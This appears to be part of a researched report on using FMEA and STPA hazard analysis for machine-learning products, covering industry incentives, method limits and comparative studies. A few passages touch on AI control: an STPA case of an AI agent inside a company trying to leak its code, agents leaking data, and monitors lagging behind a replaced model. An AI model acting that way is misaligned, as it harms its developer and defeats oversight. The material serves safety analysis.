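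Some parts of an analysis go out of date faster than others. The clinic in the earlier example might retrain its message-sorting model every month while the same manager sets the threshold and the same nurses read the routine queue each morning. The STPA scenario about the raised threshold would still apply after each retraining, but the FMEA's occurrence rating for missed messages might not. A team that analysed the slower-changing parts of a system first would have less to redo.

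### Why review looks like delay

According to Rismani and colleagues, companies typically reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products and features. A risk assessment takes time away from this work. It takes a few days even if it finds nothing, and if it finds a problem, the team may have to postpone the launch, since some fixes take months or even years. Neither outcome improves the measures managers use to judge the team, so even people who think review is worthwhile see it as a delay. A research scientist imagined a product team replying that an assessment would be nice, but "it doesn't align with how I'm being measured". An ethics analyst said the work "can inhibit the bottom line and a product launch".

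Product managers give a similar account. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. One manager said that promotions and rewards were "very tied to shipping stuff". But only 37 per cent of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, while 77 per cent named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like.

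Incentives seem to matter most for work that needs a team or special training. About 47 per cent of respondents had considered data privacy and acted to protect it, which one person can do alone. Only 25 per cent had audited a generative AI tool, and 14 per cent had done adversarial testing or red-teaming. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to have done audits and similarly demanding work. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant link between incentives and protecting privacy or documenting data and models. FMEA and STPA take several people many hours, so they resemble audits more than privacy checks. The survey cannot establish that incentives cause the difference, since companies that offer them may also have managers who care more about the work.

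The wider research often reports the same conflict. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them report that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The count does not measure how severe the problem is, but researchers have found it repeatedly over six years and in many kinds of company.

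Incentives can also reward the wrong outcome. One of the eight people in the smaller study had worked at a company that invited employees to report potential hazards and paid a bonus if a reported failure later occurred. Under that rule, an employee whose warning led colleagues to prevent the failure would receive no bonus.

### When review is optional

Participants from four of the six companies in the study by Rismani and colleagues said that their employer had a formal ethics review team or programme. Where review was voluntary, teams adopted it unevenly, because companies reward launches and skipping a review saves time. The team with the tightest deadline gains the most by skipping, and it may also have had the least time to think about hazards during development. A voluntary system can therefore miss the products that most need attention.

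Deng and colleagues' review found that studies published since 2023 describe more specialised jobs, internal audits and oversight committees than earlier studies do, and in some companies compulsory checklists. In one of the reviewed studies, 26 practitioners first interviewed in 2020 said when interviewed again in 2023 that they thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously. The review also found persistent understaffing and deadlines too short for more than a superficial evaluation. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking.

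Making review compulsory would stop teams from skipping it, but would not ensure that anyone used the results. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations carry out hazard analysis mainly to placate newer recruits. Such an analysis could be complete and well documented without changing the product.

### Components that nobody owns

AI companies reuse datasets and models across many products, which makes it unclear who should check them. A product manager in the larger study described an adversarial testing dataset that product teams use to test their own products and features. Somebody therefore needs to check that it represents the people those products will affect, but the manager did not know whether that was the research team's job or the product managers'.

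The researchers and the product managers each have a reason to leave the check to the other. The researchers may not know every product that will rely on their dataset, and the product managers may not know how the researchers chose its contents. A product team can then pass its tests and launch without anyone asking whether the tests suited its users. In an FMEA worksheet, the row for this dataset would have no responsible person listed.

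Taking ownership of an assessment can also seem risky. One programme manager described teams that were trying to assess their systems without guidance and did not know how fair the systems had to be. The manager worried about a team member asking, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" Where the company sets no minimum standard, the person who takes on the assessment bears the blame for stopping too early.

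Smith and colleagues found that product managers saw themselves as upholding standards that more senior people had set. In earlier research, engineers and ethicists had expected product managers to decide whether an ethical concern should hold up a product. Some product managers, usually at larger and more specialised companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. One said he trusted that his colleagues had approved a tool as responsible before it reached him. An engineer can therefore leave a decision to a product manager, who leaves it to a compliance team that may not know about the problem.

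The difficulty grows when the parts come from different companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may have no access to data about the users of a product built on it, while the product's developer knows little about how the model was designed. Deng and colleagues found few studies of these supply chains but expect the problem to become more important as companies build more products on generative AI. An STPA team would have trouble drawing the control structure for such a product, because no single company knows all the commands and feedback.

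### Assessors without the power to act

Rismani and colleagues report that ethicists and social scientists outside the research and product teams often find the social and ethical risks. They can look for problems freely because they have no launch of their own to protect. But they can't make the fixes themselves, because they don't control the model or the product's design, so they have to build partnerships with the people who do. There are no clear guidelines on which fixes must come first and which can wait, so the decision depends on the priorities and resources of the product team, which has the strongest reason to launch.

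Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that AI companies reward releases and growth while safety reviewers have no veto, and they question the use of tests if leaders routinely launch products that fail them. They compare this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures colder than the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode those warnings. In their view, permission to raise a concern protects nobody unless the organisation has agreed in advance to treat it as decisive. Kroll and Smart also co-wrote the 30-person interview study, and their essay draws on past disasters and published research instead of new interviews, so it helps to explain the earlier findings but does not independently confirm them.

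The essay also contains evidence that software culture can let people stop a launch. At large technology companies, site reliability engineers, who keep online services running, agree with company leaders on an "error budget", a tolerable amount of failure. Launches may have to wait if a service exceeds it. Leaders can often overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues say the system works mainly because leaders committed themselves in advance.

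The comparison is encouraging, but reliability is easier to argue for because a company quickly loses customers and revenue when its service goes down. If the clinic's manager raises the threshold too far, a patient is harmed, and the company that made the model may never hear of it.

### Different words for harm and failure

People from different disciplines often look for different things when they assess risk. One product manager said "sociologists come from the harm perspective", whereas engineers often think about failure. Participants in the larger study used at least three definitions of social and ethical risk: harm to users or society, a breach of the company's published AI principles, and a violation of human rights. They said the lack of common terms caused misunderstanding and slowed their work.

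In the clinic example, an engineer asked to list the model's failures could truthfully report none, while a social scientist asked to list harms might begin with the patient whose message waited overnight. The two could then disagree about whether there was a problem at all. STPA's distinction between hazards and losses could help them, but only after both had learned it. Rismani and colleagues concluded that someone would need to translate the terminology of STPA and FMEA for machine learning.

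People's professional training also affects which remedies they prefer. Engineers tended to propose new training data, filters and changes to the model, while ethicists, social scientists and designers favoured changes to the interface, to company policy or to what users are told. Participants generally agreed that more than one kind of remedy was necessary. Some wanted to keep their definitions loose, because a strict one might exclude a harm that nobody had yet seen from a new technology.

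Hazard discussions sometimes exclude people with relevant expertise. One interviewee told Martelaro and colleagues that his team usually left a designer out of these conversations "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Yet a designer may know best how users will misunderstand a system. A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from the safety team because they did not think the team was technical enough. Bringing in outsiders also takes time and money, since the project team has to find them and explain the system before they can contribute.

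Later research suggests the communication gap has persisted. Deng and colleagues cite interview studies from 2021 to 2024 in which many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions engineers could carry out. Technical staff often lacked training in explaining their results to others.

### Reasons not to write hazards down

Interviewees told Martelaro and colleagues that the desire to avoid culpability had discouraged some organisations from looking for hazards. A hazard analysis produces a written list of what could go wrong, and after an accident that list could become evidence that the company had known about the danger and accepted it.

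The three researchers saw the same caution while recruiting. They approached 37 people, many through personal connections, and only eight had agreed to talk by the time they wrote the paper. Two of the eight asked to see the questions beforehand to get approval to discuss the subject. Some people refused because they were too busy, but the researchers suspected that the risk of legal liability made the subject sensitive. If so, their sample probably leaves out the companies with the most to hide.

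Liability can also push companies towards hazard analysis, as lawsuits in the car industry have shown, because a court may punish a manufacturer for a danger that it should have foreseen. A company has less reason to avoid looking for hazards if it expects courts to consider what a careful company would have found, as well as what it knew.

Employees may also hesitate for fear of losing their jobs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's framework lets any employee report a possible violation of the policy but guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Someone with that fear might prefer to raise a hazard in conversation, which would leave no written record for the next team.

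### First reactions to FMEA and STPA

Despite these obstacles, participants in the larger study strongly agreed that FMEA and STPA would give their work a useful structure. One research scientist called the explicit listing of failure modes and causes "a really useful framework for machine learning systems". Others valued STPA for relating a model to the people and other systems around it. A product manager liked that it begins with bad outcomes for users, and several participants appreciated its four categories of unsafe control action. Many also wanted to use the methods earlier in development than they use their current assessments, while designers could still turn a finding into a requirement.

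Some of this enthusiasm may have been politeness, since the participants were talking to a researcher who had just presented the methods, and they could praise them without committing to weeks of work. Their objections are stronger evidence, because politeness would have discouraged them. The company that tried the new hazard analysis method similarly admired the idea but found it impractical.

Participants found FMEA more familiar than STPA. Many had used something like it, and a few noticed that it resembled the foresight exercises they already ran. Its worksheet also suits the common habit of tracing a chain of causes and looking for a place to break it. A research scientist said that colleagues who think this way would have to accept that the same events can be related in several ways at once before using STPA.

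STPA also requires more coordination. It examines interactions between systems that separate teams build, so one analysis may need engineers and subject specialists from several teams, each with its own launch date and managers to satisfy. A programme manager said that STPA "will require greater organization across teams". Participants were interested in exploring it only if they could see concrete evidence of how it worked and what it delivered. They also doubted whether they could draw boundaries around a general-purpose model or score the likelihood of a social harm.

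Both methods would require new skills. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change people's roles over time. In the smaller study, a consultant described a client that had struggled to train and support its staff in STPA. The software engineering instructor taught fault tree analysis, an older method that works back from an unwanted event to its possible causes, but saw no evidence that students used it afterwards.

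Participants therefore asked for simple processes that people from many backgrounds could use. But people can misuse a simple process if they don't understand the reasoning behind its steps. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. A team could likewise fill in an FMEA worksheet by multiplying guesses and get a risk priority number that looks credible.

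### Start-ups, frontier laboratories and ordinary engineers

Most of this evidence comes from large companies. Four of the six companies in the study by Rismani and colleagues were large multinationals, and the smaller study included only one start-up founder. An interviewee in that smaller study observed that many small companies employ only data scientists and expect them to engineer the whole product as well. These data scientists may lack the experience or interest to do so, and they tend to think about hazards in the model and overlook the product around it.

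Deng and colleagues found that start-ups have more difficulty than large companies in supporting responsible-AI work. Their staff may recognise its importance but can do little of it because the company must focus on surviving. Start-ups probably also face different obstacles. In a company of six people, everyone knows who built the dataset, so unclear ownership and coordination between teams should matter less, but finding two free afternoons for an FMEA could be much harder.

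Researchers also know little about the companies that build the most capable models. Most studies in the review concern older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that classify or predict, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These laboratories may have more money for safety work than an ordinary software company and face fiercer competition to release models. It is unclear which affects their willingness to try hazard analysis more.

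The interviews also do not represent the typical employee. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) distinguishes "champions", who are already motivated to lead responsible-AI work, from colleagues who encounter such questions only as part of another job. Much of the earlier research studied champions, and it is unclear whether methods that suit them would suit everyone else. The 30 participants in the larger study all specialised in social and ethical risk. They were probably more open to new methods than most of their colleagues, and they may have been quicker to blame incentives than to question whether the reviews were worth the delay. Only two of the 30 were engineers. Product engineers might have given a different account, since they would have to supply much of the technical knowledge for an analysis and then make the changes.

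## Where machine-learning systems fit the methods poorly

Some objections to FMEA and STPA concern the technology itself and would remain even if a team had time, training and a manager who wanted the results. Engineers may object that a trained model has no parts to list, or that nobody knows how often it will fail. They can also use technical objections as a respectable excuse to avoid work that nobody rewards. One way to check whether an objection is valid is to try the methods on machine-learning systems and see where the analysis gets stuck, as several research teams have done.

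### A component nobody can take apart

An FMEA begins with a list of parts or functions. A pump, for example, has a seal, a motor and a shaft, each designed for a specific purpose. A machine-learning model has no such list. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts automatically, and a large language model has billions of them. Nobody designed a particular group of parameters to recognise chest pain, and the ones involved also contribute to other tasks. An analyst therefore cannot go through them row by row and ask how each could fail.

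Building a model does have steps, so a team can run a process FMEA on those instead. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), cited in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), does this for safety-critical applications. A team can also treat the finished model as a single part with one function, such as scoring messages, and list how that function could go wrong without explaining why. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version of FMEA that sorts failures by source, such as data, the model, software tools, staff or governance.

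STPA needs even less knowledge of what happens inside the model. Analysts include pilots in control structures even though nobody can list the functions of a pilot's brain. They assume that the pilot will sometimes misjudge a situation, then ask what would happen and what would catch the mistake. They can treat a model the same way, as one unreliable part of a larger system, and look for a design in which a wrong output does little damage.

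In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose using STPA to find hazards in the work of AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and operate software tools. An agent might leak private data or overwrite an important record. Doshi and colleagues argue that safeguards built into the model make an agent more reliable but cannot guarantee that the system is safe. They propose turning the STPA results into enforceable rules about where data may go and in what order tools may run. These rules would still apply when the model made a bad choice. Mylius used STPA on a case in which an agent working inside an AI company might itself try to leak the company's code.

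This reply holds only if something outside the model can catch or limit its errors. The clinic in the earlier example can have a nurse skim the routine queue, but someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and acts on the answer has no second check. Existing checks may also be weaker than they look. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the intent stated in the explanation instead of judging the code independently. They inferred this from public documents and did not observe reviewers at work.

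Treating the model as one part also leaves its errors unexplained. An FMEA team can trace a stuck valve to corrosion, and an engineer can choose another metal. But if the clinic's model misses a message about chest tightness, the team may only be able to enter a guess in the causes column, such as too few similar messages in the training data.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that combined STPA with machine learning and found a similar gap. None examined a model's internal workings. All but two covered only the system in operation and left out data collection and training, where many faults begin. More than half altered STPA or combined it with another method. Most concerned vehicles, ships and robots, which have defined tasks, so the survey offers little evidence about general-purpose models.

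Qi and colleagues extended STPA to cover a model's development and its internal layers, and tried this on an automatic braking system. The extended analysis found errors that ordinary STPA could not, such as an incomplete reward function (the scoring rule that steers the model's training). They also judged it slower and more difficult. The remedies for one fault inside the model included more varied training data and other standard techniques that a machine-learning engineer would probably have tried anyway.

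The objection is therefore valid against using FMEA or STPA to explain why a model makes a particular error. A team can still use either method to analyse the system around the model, where the clinic's hazard arose.

### No fixed use and no fixed user

STPA begins by defining the system's purpose and the losses to avoid, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Analysts usually limit the analysis to one product or one stage of work, and state which one they chose.

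In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues tried FMEA and STPA on text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions. The lead researcher also led the 30-person interview study. The team held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or released such models. They then ran both analyses at each of three stages, without adapting either method to social or ethical risks.

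| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Use by a filmmaker | 11 | 9 |

Preparing the data involved six filtering steps, such as removing sexual images and non-English text. The FMEA showed that the language filter might remove new English words, or words that only some social groups use. The model would then serve artists from those groups badly. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this failure. Twelve of the 22 failure modes at this stage had clear social or ethical implications, and the rest concerned performance, such as having too little data left to train a good model.

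The STPA found the same problem with the language filter, and also found problems between teams that no test of the model alone would reveal. For example, the staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. At the second stage, the control structure had no feedback from the image filter to the product team, so the people adjusting the model would not see what the filter was blocking.

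Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, on top of the workshops and interviews. That is a modest amount of work for 94 entries, although many overlap. The study was a demonstration with clear limits. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The researchers used plausible reconstructions of the control structures, not records of how a particular company worked. They checked their findings against published literature, which can show that others worry about a hazard but not that it occurs in a given product.

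Rismani and colleagues also warn that the choice of scope can drastically change the results. A poor choice can hide a hazard completely. For example, a team that analysed only the filmmaker's work would never have found the late filtering requirements.

This objection is weak for a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model, because the company knows its product and roughly who will use it. The model's developer can analyse its own data preparation, release decisions and internal use of the model. The developer has to rely on model evaluations, limits on use and customer reports for products that other companies have yet to invent.

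### Scores built on guesses

FMEA requires analysts to estimate how often each failure will occur. A carmaker can often do this from test results and warranty claims. Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Is a Major Advance* (2020) notes that older car industry manuals tied the occurrence rating to a probability, so that a failure at least 50 per cent likely scored 10. A company launching a new AI product has no comparable record. It can measure common errors by testing a sample, as the clinic could by having nurses check 500 old messages. Rare failures are harder to measure, and Carlucci and colleagues point out that there are no past cases of a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

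Estimates are unreliable in established fields too. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the ratings of two English hospital teams with three years of incident reports about the same two antibiotics. How often the teams thought a failure happened had little relationship to how often staff had reported it. The teams expected one type of failure every three or four days, but it was rare in the incident database. Hospital staff do not report every incident, so the teams may have been closer to the truth than the comparison suggests.

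The risk priority number (RPN) magnifies such uncertainty. Suppose a failure has a severity of 9 and a detection rating of 7, and the team can say only that its occurrence rating is between 2 and 8. The RPN could then range from 126 to 504, so the team's guess about occurrence could put the failure near the top of the list or well down it.

Accurate ratings would not solve the problem, because multiplying them can give very different failures the same risk priority number (RPN). A failure that might kill a patient, rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection, scores 72. So does a failure that might waste a nurse's time, rated 3, 6 and 4. According to Shebl and colleagues, 24 combinations of ratings produce an RPN of 72.

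The underlying mistake is multiplying ordinal ratings, which rank things without measuring the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. How much a single point changes the RPN also depends on the other two ratings. If occurrence and detection are both 8, raising severity from 3 to 4 adds 64 to the RPN. If occurrence is 3 and detection is 8, raising severity from 8 to 9 adds only 24, although that increase may matter far more to the person harmed.

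Carmakers have largely accepted this criticism. Their suppliers used to follow separate American and German manuals, until the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German carmakers' association (VDA) published a joint handbook in June 2019. AIAG (2019) called it the first international guide to FMEA. The VDA's white paper, *Failure mode and effects analysis*, states that a new measure, Action Priority, replaces the RPN.

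Teams still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but they look up the combination in a table instead of multiplying. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. *Action Priority in new FMEA as factor for Resources Management* (Anackovski, Kuzmanov and Pasic, 2021) explains that a team with a High result must improve the controls or justify in writing why the existing ones are adequate. With a Medium result it should do so, and with a Low result it may. The categories rank the need for action and do not measure risk.

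The table that Anackovski and colleagues reproduce gives these results:

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 | High |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 504 | High |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 | Low |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 | Low |

Action Priority separates the two failures that share an RPN of 120. It also removes the effect of the uncertain occurrence rating in the earlier example, since the result is High for every value from 2 to 8. But it gives the two failures that score 72 the same Low priority, even though one is much more severe. A guessed rating can also still change the priority. With a severity of 9 and a detection rating of 4, the result changes from Low to High when occurrence rises from 3 to 4.

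Having a nurse skim the routine queue cut the clinic's RPN for missed messages to 108, below the tablet manufacturer's cut-off of 125. Under Action Priority, the failure would be rated High with or without the skimming, so the clinic would have to make missed messages rarer or explain in writing why skimming was enough.

*Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) compared Action Priority with the risk priority number (RPN) on 10,000 simulated sets of ratings. About 8 per cent of the sets with a High priority had an RPN below 100, so a company that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have ignored them. Real ratings are less evenly spread than simulated ones, and the proportion would differ between companies.

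A comparison on real work gave more mixed results. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (Rangel, Studinski and colleagues, 2026), nine physicists from different Canadian cancer centres rated 63 failure modes. When the highest severity, lowest occurrence and average detection ratings for each failure mode were combined, the older approach selected 30 failure modes for attention and Action Priority selected seven of those 30. The older approach selected so many partly because it included every failure with a severity of 8 or more.

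Rangel and colleagues conclude that Action Priority seemed less affected by differences between the physicists' scores, but their own counts partly contradict this. Action Priority selected eight failure modes with average scores and 38 with the worst score anyone gave, while the older approach selected 24 and 30. The older approach is steadier partly because it is designed to always take the top quarter of the RPNs.

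Action Priority left out 23 failure modes, 16 of which had a severity of at least 8. Those 16 ranked Low because the physicists thought them rare or easy to detect. The physicists had years of experience treating patients, but a team with a new AI product might give the same low ratings with much less reason.

STPA avoids the problem by leaving likelihood out, but this leaves the team with a long list of findings and little help in deciding where to start. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because they said estimates based on public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". They said a developer with its own incident records should do the ranking. A team without such records has only the ranking of the losses to guide it.

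This objection is a valid criticism of the RPN, and Action Priority only partly addresses it. But the objection is a poor reason to reject FMEA as a whole, because a team can list failure modes, effects and controls without calculating an RPN.

### Models that change after the analysis

The interviews showed that frequent retraining puts an analysis out of date. Changing a language model's prompt, the written instructions that steer it, can do the same, and an engineer can do it in a minute. A team can start with the parts that change slowly, and can also include retraining and prompt changes in the analysis.

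Suppose the clinic installs a new version of its model and keeps the old threshold. If the new version generally gives lower scores, some messages that used to reach the urgent queue may no longer do so, even if the new version is better at telling urgent messages from routine ones. In STPA, "the manager installs a new model before anyone has checked the threshold" is an unsafe control action, because the command comes too early. The remedy is a rule that someone must check the threshold before the manager installs any future version.

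Carlucci and colleagues identified a larger form of this problem. When an AI company replaces the model it uses internally, the monitoring may still be calibrated to the old one, so the safeguards can suddenly lag behind the model's abilities. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a language-model tool that assists with hazard analysis. It found hazards such as governing rules that change between runs and a report issued with unresolved errors.

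Someone still has to notice each change and decide whether it calls for a new analysis, but that is much more a matter of assigning responsibility than a limit of the method.

### Harms that are hard to place

Unlike a collision, which happens at a particular time and place, unfair treatment may build up across thousands of people without any one decision looking wrong. One hazard in the text-to-image study was a training dataset that did not represent people diversely, but its definition included no threshold for sufficient diversity. A team that wants to prevent a social hazard needs a limit it can measure, just as engineers can measure whether two aircraft are too close together.

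In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues examined this difficulty by applying STPA to two systems. The first was a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors and pharmacists see it when they write or fill certain prescriptions, and the researchers counted 27 US jurisdictions that used such a score. Five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert carried out the analysis. They had no access to a real scoring system and worked from manuals, state rules and earlier research.

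They found that the programmes are meant to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score targets the illegal sale or misuse of prescribed drugs. A patient who cannot get a prescription may turn to something more dangerous, so meeting the target could work against the programmes' purpose. The control structure also revealed pressure on doctors. The programmes keep totals for each doctor's patients, so a doctor might refuse a patient the most effective treatment to protect those totals.

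Jatho and colleagues say that the first steps of STPA revealed the mismatch, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to find it. This comparison overstates STPA's advantage, because others had already published the problem. Jatho and colleagues also note that overdose deaths rose while prescribing fell, but this does not show that the scores caused any deaths.

The second system was facial recognition for police investigations, for which a team of five identified 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. They separated losses to individuals from losses that exist only at the level of society, which made the list easier to work with. They also placed the development team in the control structure. If that team failed to define a measure of success that included social effects, they counted this as an unsafe control action that could contribute to a wrongful arrest warrant.

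Such omissions become serious when a system is used on many people. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy, used once on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City, would misidentify 5,400 of them. A developer could report that accuracy truthfully even if the product regularly sent police to the wrong person.

Jatho and colleagues report that a team can spend considerable time moving between levels of abstraction and trying different versions of the losses, hazards and controllers. Carlucci and colleagues avoided some of this by drawing the boundary of their analysis around the AI developer. They treated harm to the public as a loss for society, a higher-level stakeholder, because combining the two levels would have made the analysis too diffuse to produce clear requirements. This made the analysis manageable but left the harm to the public for somebody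 else to analyse.

This objection is still partly valid. STPA can link a social harm to particular decisions and the people who make them, but it cannot determine how much unequal treatment is too much. Stakeholders have to set that limit before the analysis can yield a testable requirement. FMEA poses a further difficulty because the team must rate the harm's severity from 1 to 10. Rismani and colleagues used scales from car industry standards, which were not written for harms such as stereotypes or lost artistic opportunities.

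### Different analysts, different answers

Two analysts may draw different control structures for the same model, whereas two people who test it on the same data should get nearly the same result. Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, quotes the STPA handbook's description of a system as "a model conceived by the viewer". One analyst might include the clinic's software supplier as a controller, while another might leave it outside the system boundary and never consider its commands.

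Researchers have measured the same weakness in FMEA. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises a 2009 experiment in which two hospital teams analysed the use of the same two antibiotics. Each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their risk priority numbers (RPNs) added up to 1,165 and 4,518, and they disagreed completely about the five most important failures.

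Ratings differ within teams too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, the British radiotherapy study, staff first scored 34 failure modes individually, and for half of them the scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points. The Canadian physicists still disagreed after discussing their ratings, most of all about detection, partly because their centres used different equipment and procedures. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found that the scales varied between studies and advised against analysing the studies' scores together.

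Analysts therefore also differ when they assess systems without machine learning, although an unfamiliar system with few agreed boundaries probably makes the variation worse. Carlucci and colleagues regard such variation as normal for qualitative safety methods, which they say make judgements open to inspection without eliminating them. For example, a reader can see that an analyst left out the software supplier, and can object to the omission. Choosing tests for a model also requires judgement, which is easy to overlook when the result is a precise score.

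A formal method for writing loss scenarios can help. Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, presents one in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2025) that is meant to guide beginners who get stuck and let reviewers find gaps. But it cannot restore a controller that the analyst left out of the diagram two steps earlier, so people who know the work need to review the control structure separately.

Jatho and colleagues describe STPA as repeatable, but only one team carried out each of their analyses. They acknowledge that the results depend much more on the experts involved than they do in conventional safety analysis. The text-to-image study had one lead analyst, whose colleagues commented on drafts. Neither study can show how many of its findings a second team would have reached.

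This objection is still valid, and it limits how the results should be used. A regulator should not compare two companies by their total RPNs, and a company should not treat a finished analysis as proof that it has found every hazard. Individual findings are easier to trust because people can check them directly. For example, the clinic's manager could find out in an afternoon whether anyone counts the urgent messages that end up in the routine queue, no matter who drew the control structure.

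## Whether the methods find enough to justify their cost

The practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed wanted concrete evidence of what STPA delivers before they would explore it. Most existing evidence concerns vehicles, aircraft, medical devices and industrial plants. It suggests that STPA and FMEA each find some hazards that the other misses. None of the main comparisons measured whether either method reduced accidents.

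### One braking system, two analyses

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns a driver about an obstacle ahead and brakes the car if the driver doesn't respond. Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for an earlier study. Beer, who had 20 years' experience in industry, then did an FMEA from the same documents without seeing the STPA results. Afterwards the team matched the two sets of results.

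Sulaman and colleagues report that the FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA found 22, with 13 common to both, eight found only by the FMEA and nine only by the STPA. However, two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each. Counted as STPA hazards, the overlap is therefore 11 rather than 13, which leaves 11 STPA hazards, not nine, without an FMEA counterpart.

Three of the hazards found only by STPA involved the car braking unnecessarily, which Uber's engineers also feared when they programmed the one-second pause into their test cars. The hazards found only by FMEA included failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, slow communication between components, and an attacker's device posing as a sensor. Two of the STPA-only hazards concerned interactions between components, while none of the FMEA-only hazards did. STPA also gave more detailed causes, such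 as a signal arriving late as well as one never arriving. Neither method found a hazard caused by human error, perhaps because the system needs little human input.

The researchers did not time the work precisely but judged that both analyses took about the same time. They concluded that the methods complemented each other. However, only one analyst applied each method, so some of the differences may be due to the analysts rather than the methods. Beer was also much more experienced than Sulaman, which may have favoured FMEA.

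### A classroom experiment

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) relied less on individual analysts. Twenty-one students worked in three groups of seven. Each group used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis once, on a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. They then listed the software's safety requirements.

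| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23 per cent longer than FMEA and produced about 36 per cent more requirements, so the students listed slightly more requirements per minute with STPA. The STPA groups were close to the two-hour limit and might have continued with more time. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, which counts against the idea that STPA is too difficult for beginners.

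Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the proportion of real items that a method finds. But the three shares add up to 100 per cent, which suggests that they combined the lists without removing duplicates. If so, each share measures the relative length of one method's list. They sorted the requirements by type but did not rate their importance. Each method's average comes from only three group sessions.

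### Leveson's case against the older tools

Leveson argues that the older tools also miss many of the mistakes people make today because they focus on failed components. Operators now spend much of their time supervising automation, so their mistakes often come from misunderstanding what it is doing rather than from skipping a step in a procedure.

One of her examples is the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005. Operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that gave them inaccurate information. Managers had put off maintenance and ignored warnings. Few of these causes were random breakdowns, so an analysis of broken parts alone would have missed most of them.

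This argument shows that STPA can describe more kinds of causes, but not that analysts using it will find them. The collision avoidance study supports the argument only modestly. In that study, FMEA found many software hazards, although STPA's advocates had written that traditional methods could not identify software errors.

Leveson presented results from industry in a chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013), where she reported that STPA had outperformed the older methods in every comparison:

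- A team spent a year on an FMEA of a blood gas analyser, a medical device, and found 75 hazardous scenarios. It missed the one that later led to a recall. One person using STPA found 175 scenarios in two weeks, including nine that led to the hazard behind the recall.
- Two people spent three months applying STPA to the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard analyses. They found so many ways in which a missile might launch by accident that the government delayed deployment for six months to fix them.
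- Japan's space agency tried STPA on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. The analysis found everything in the existing fault tree, as well as further hazards in the software and in the coordination between astronauts and ground controllers.
- The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, had experts apply several methods, including FMEA, to a real nuclear plant design. Only STPA found a scenario for an accident that had already happened at a plant of that design, which the analysts did not know about.

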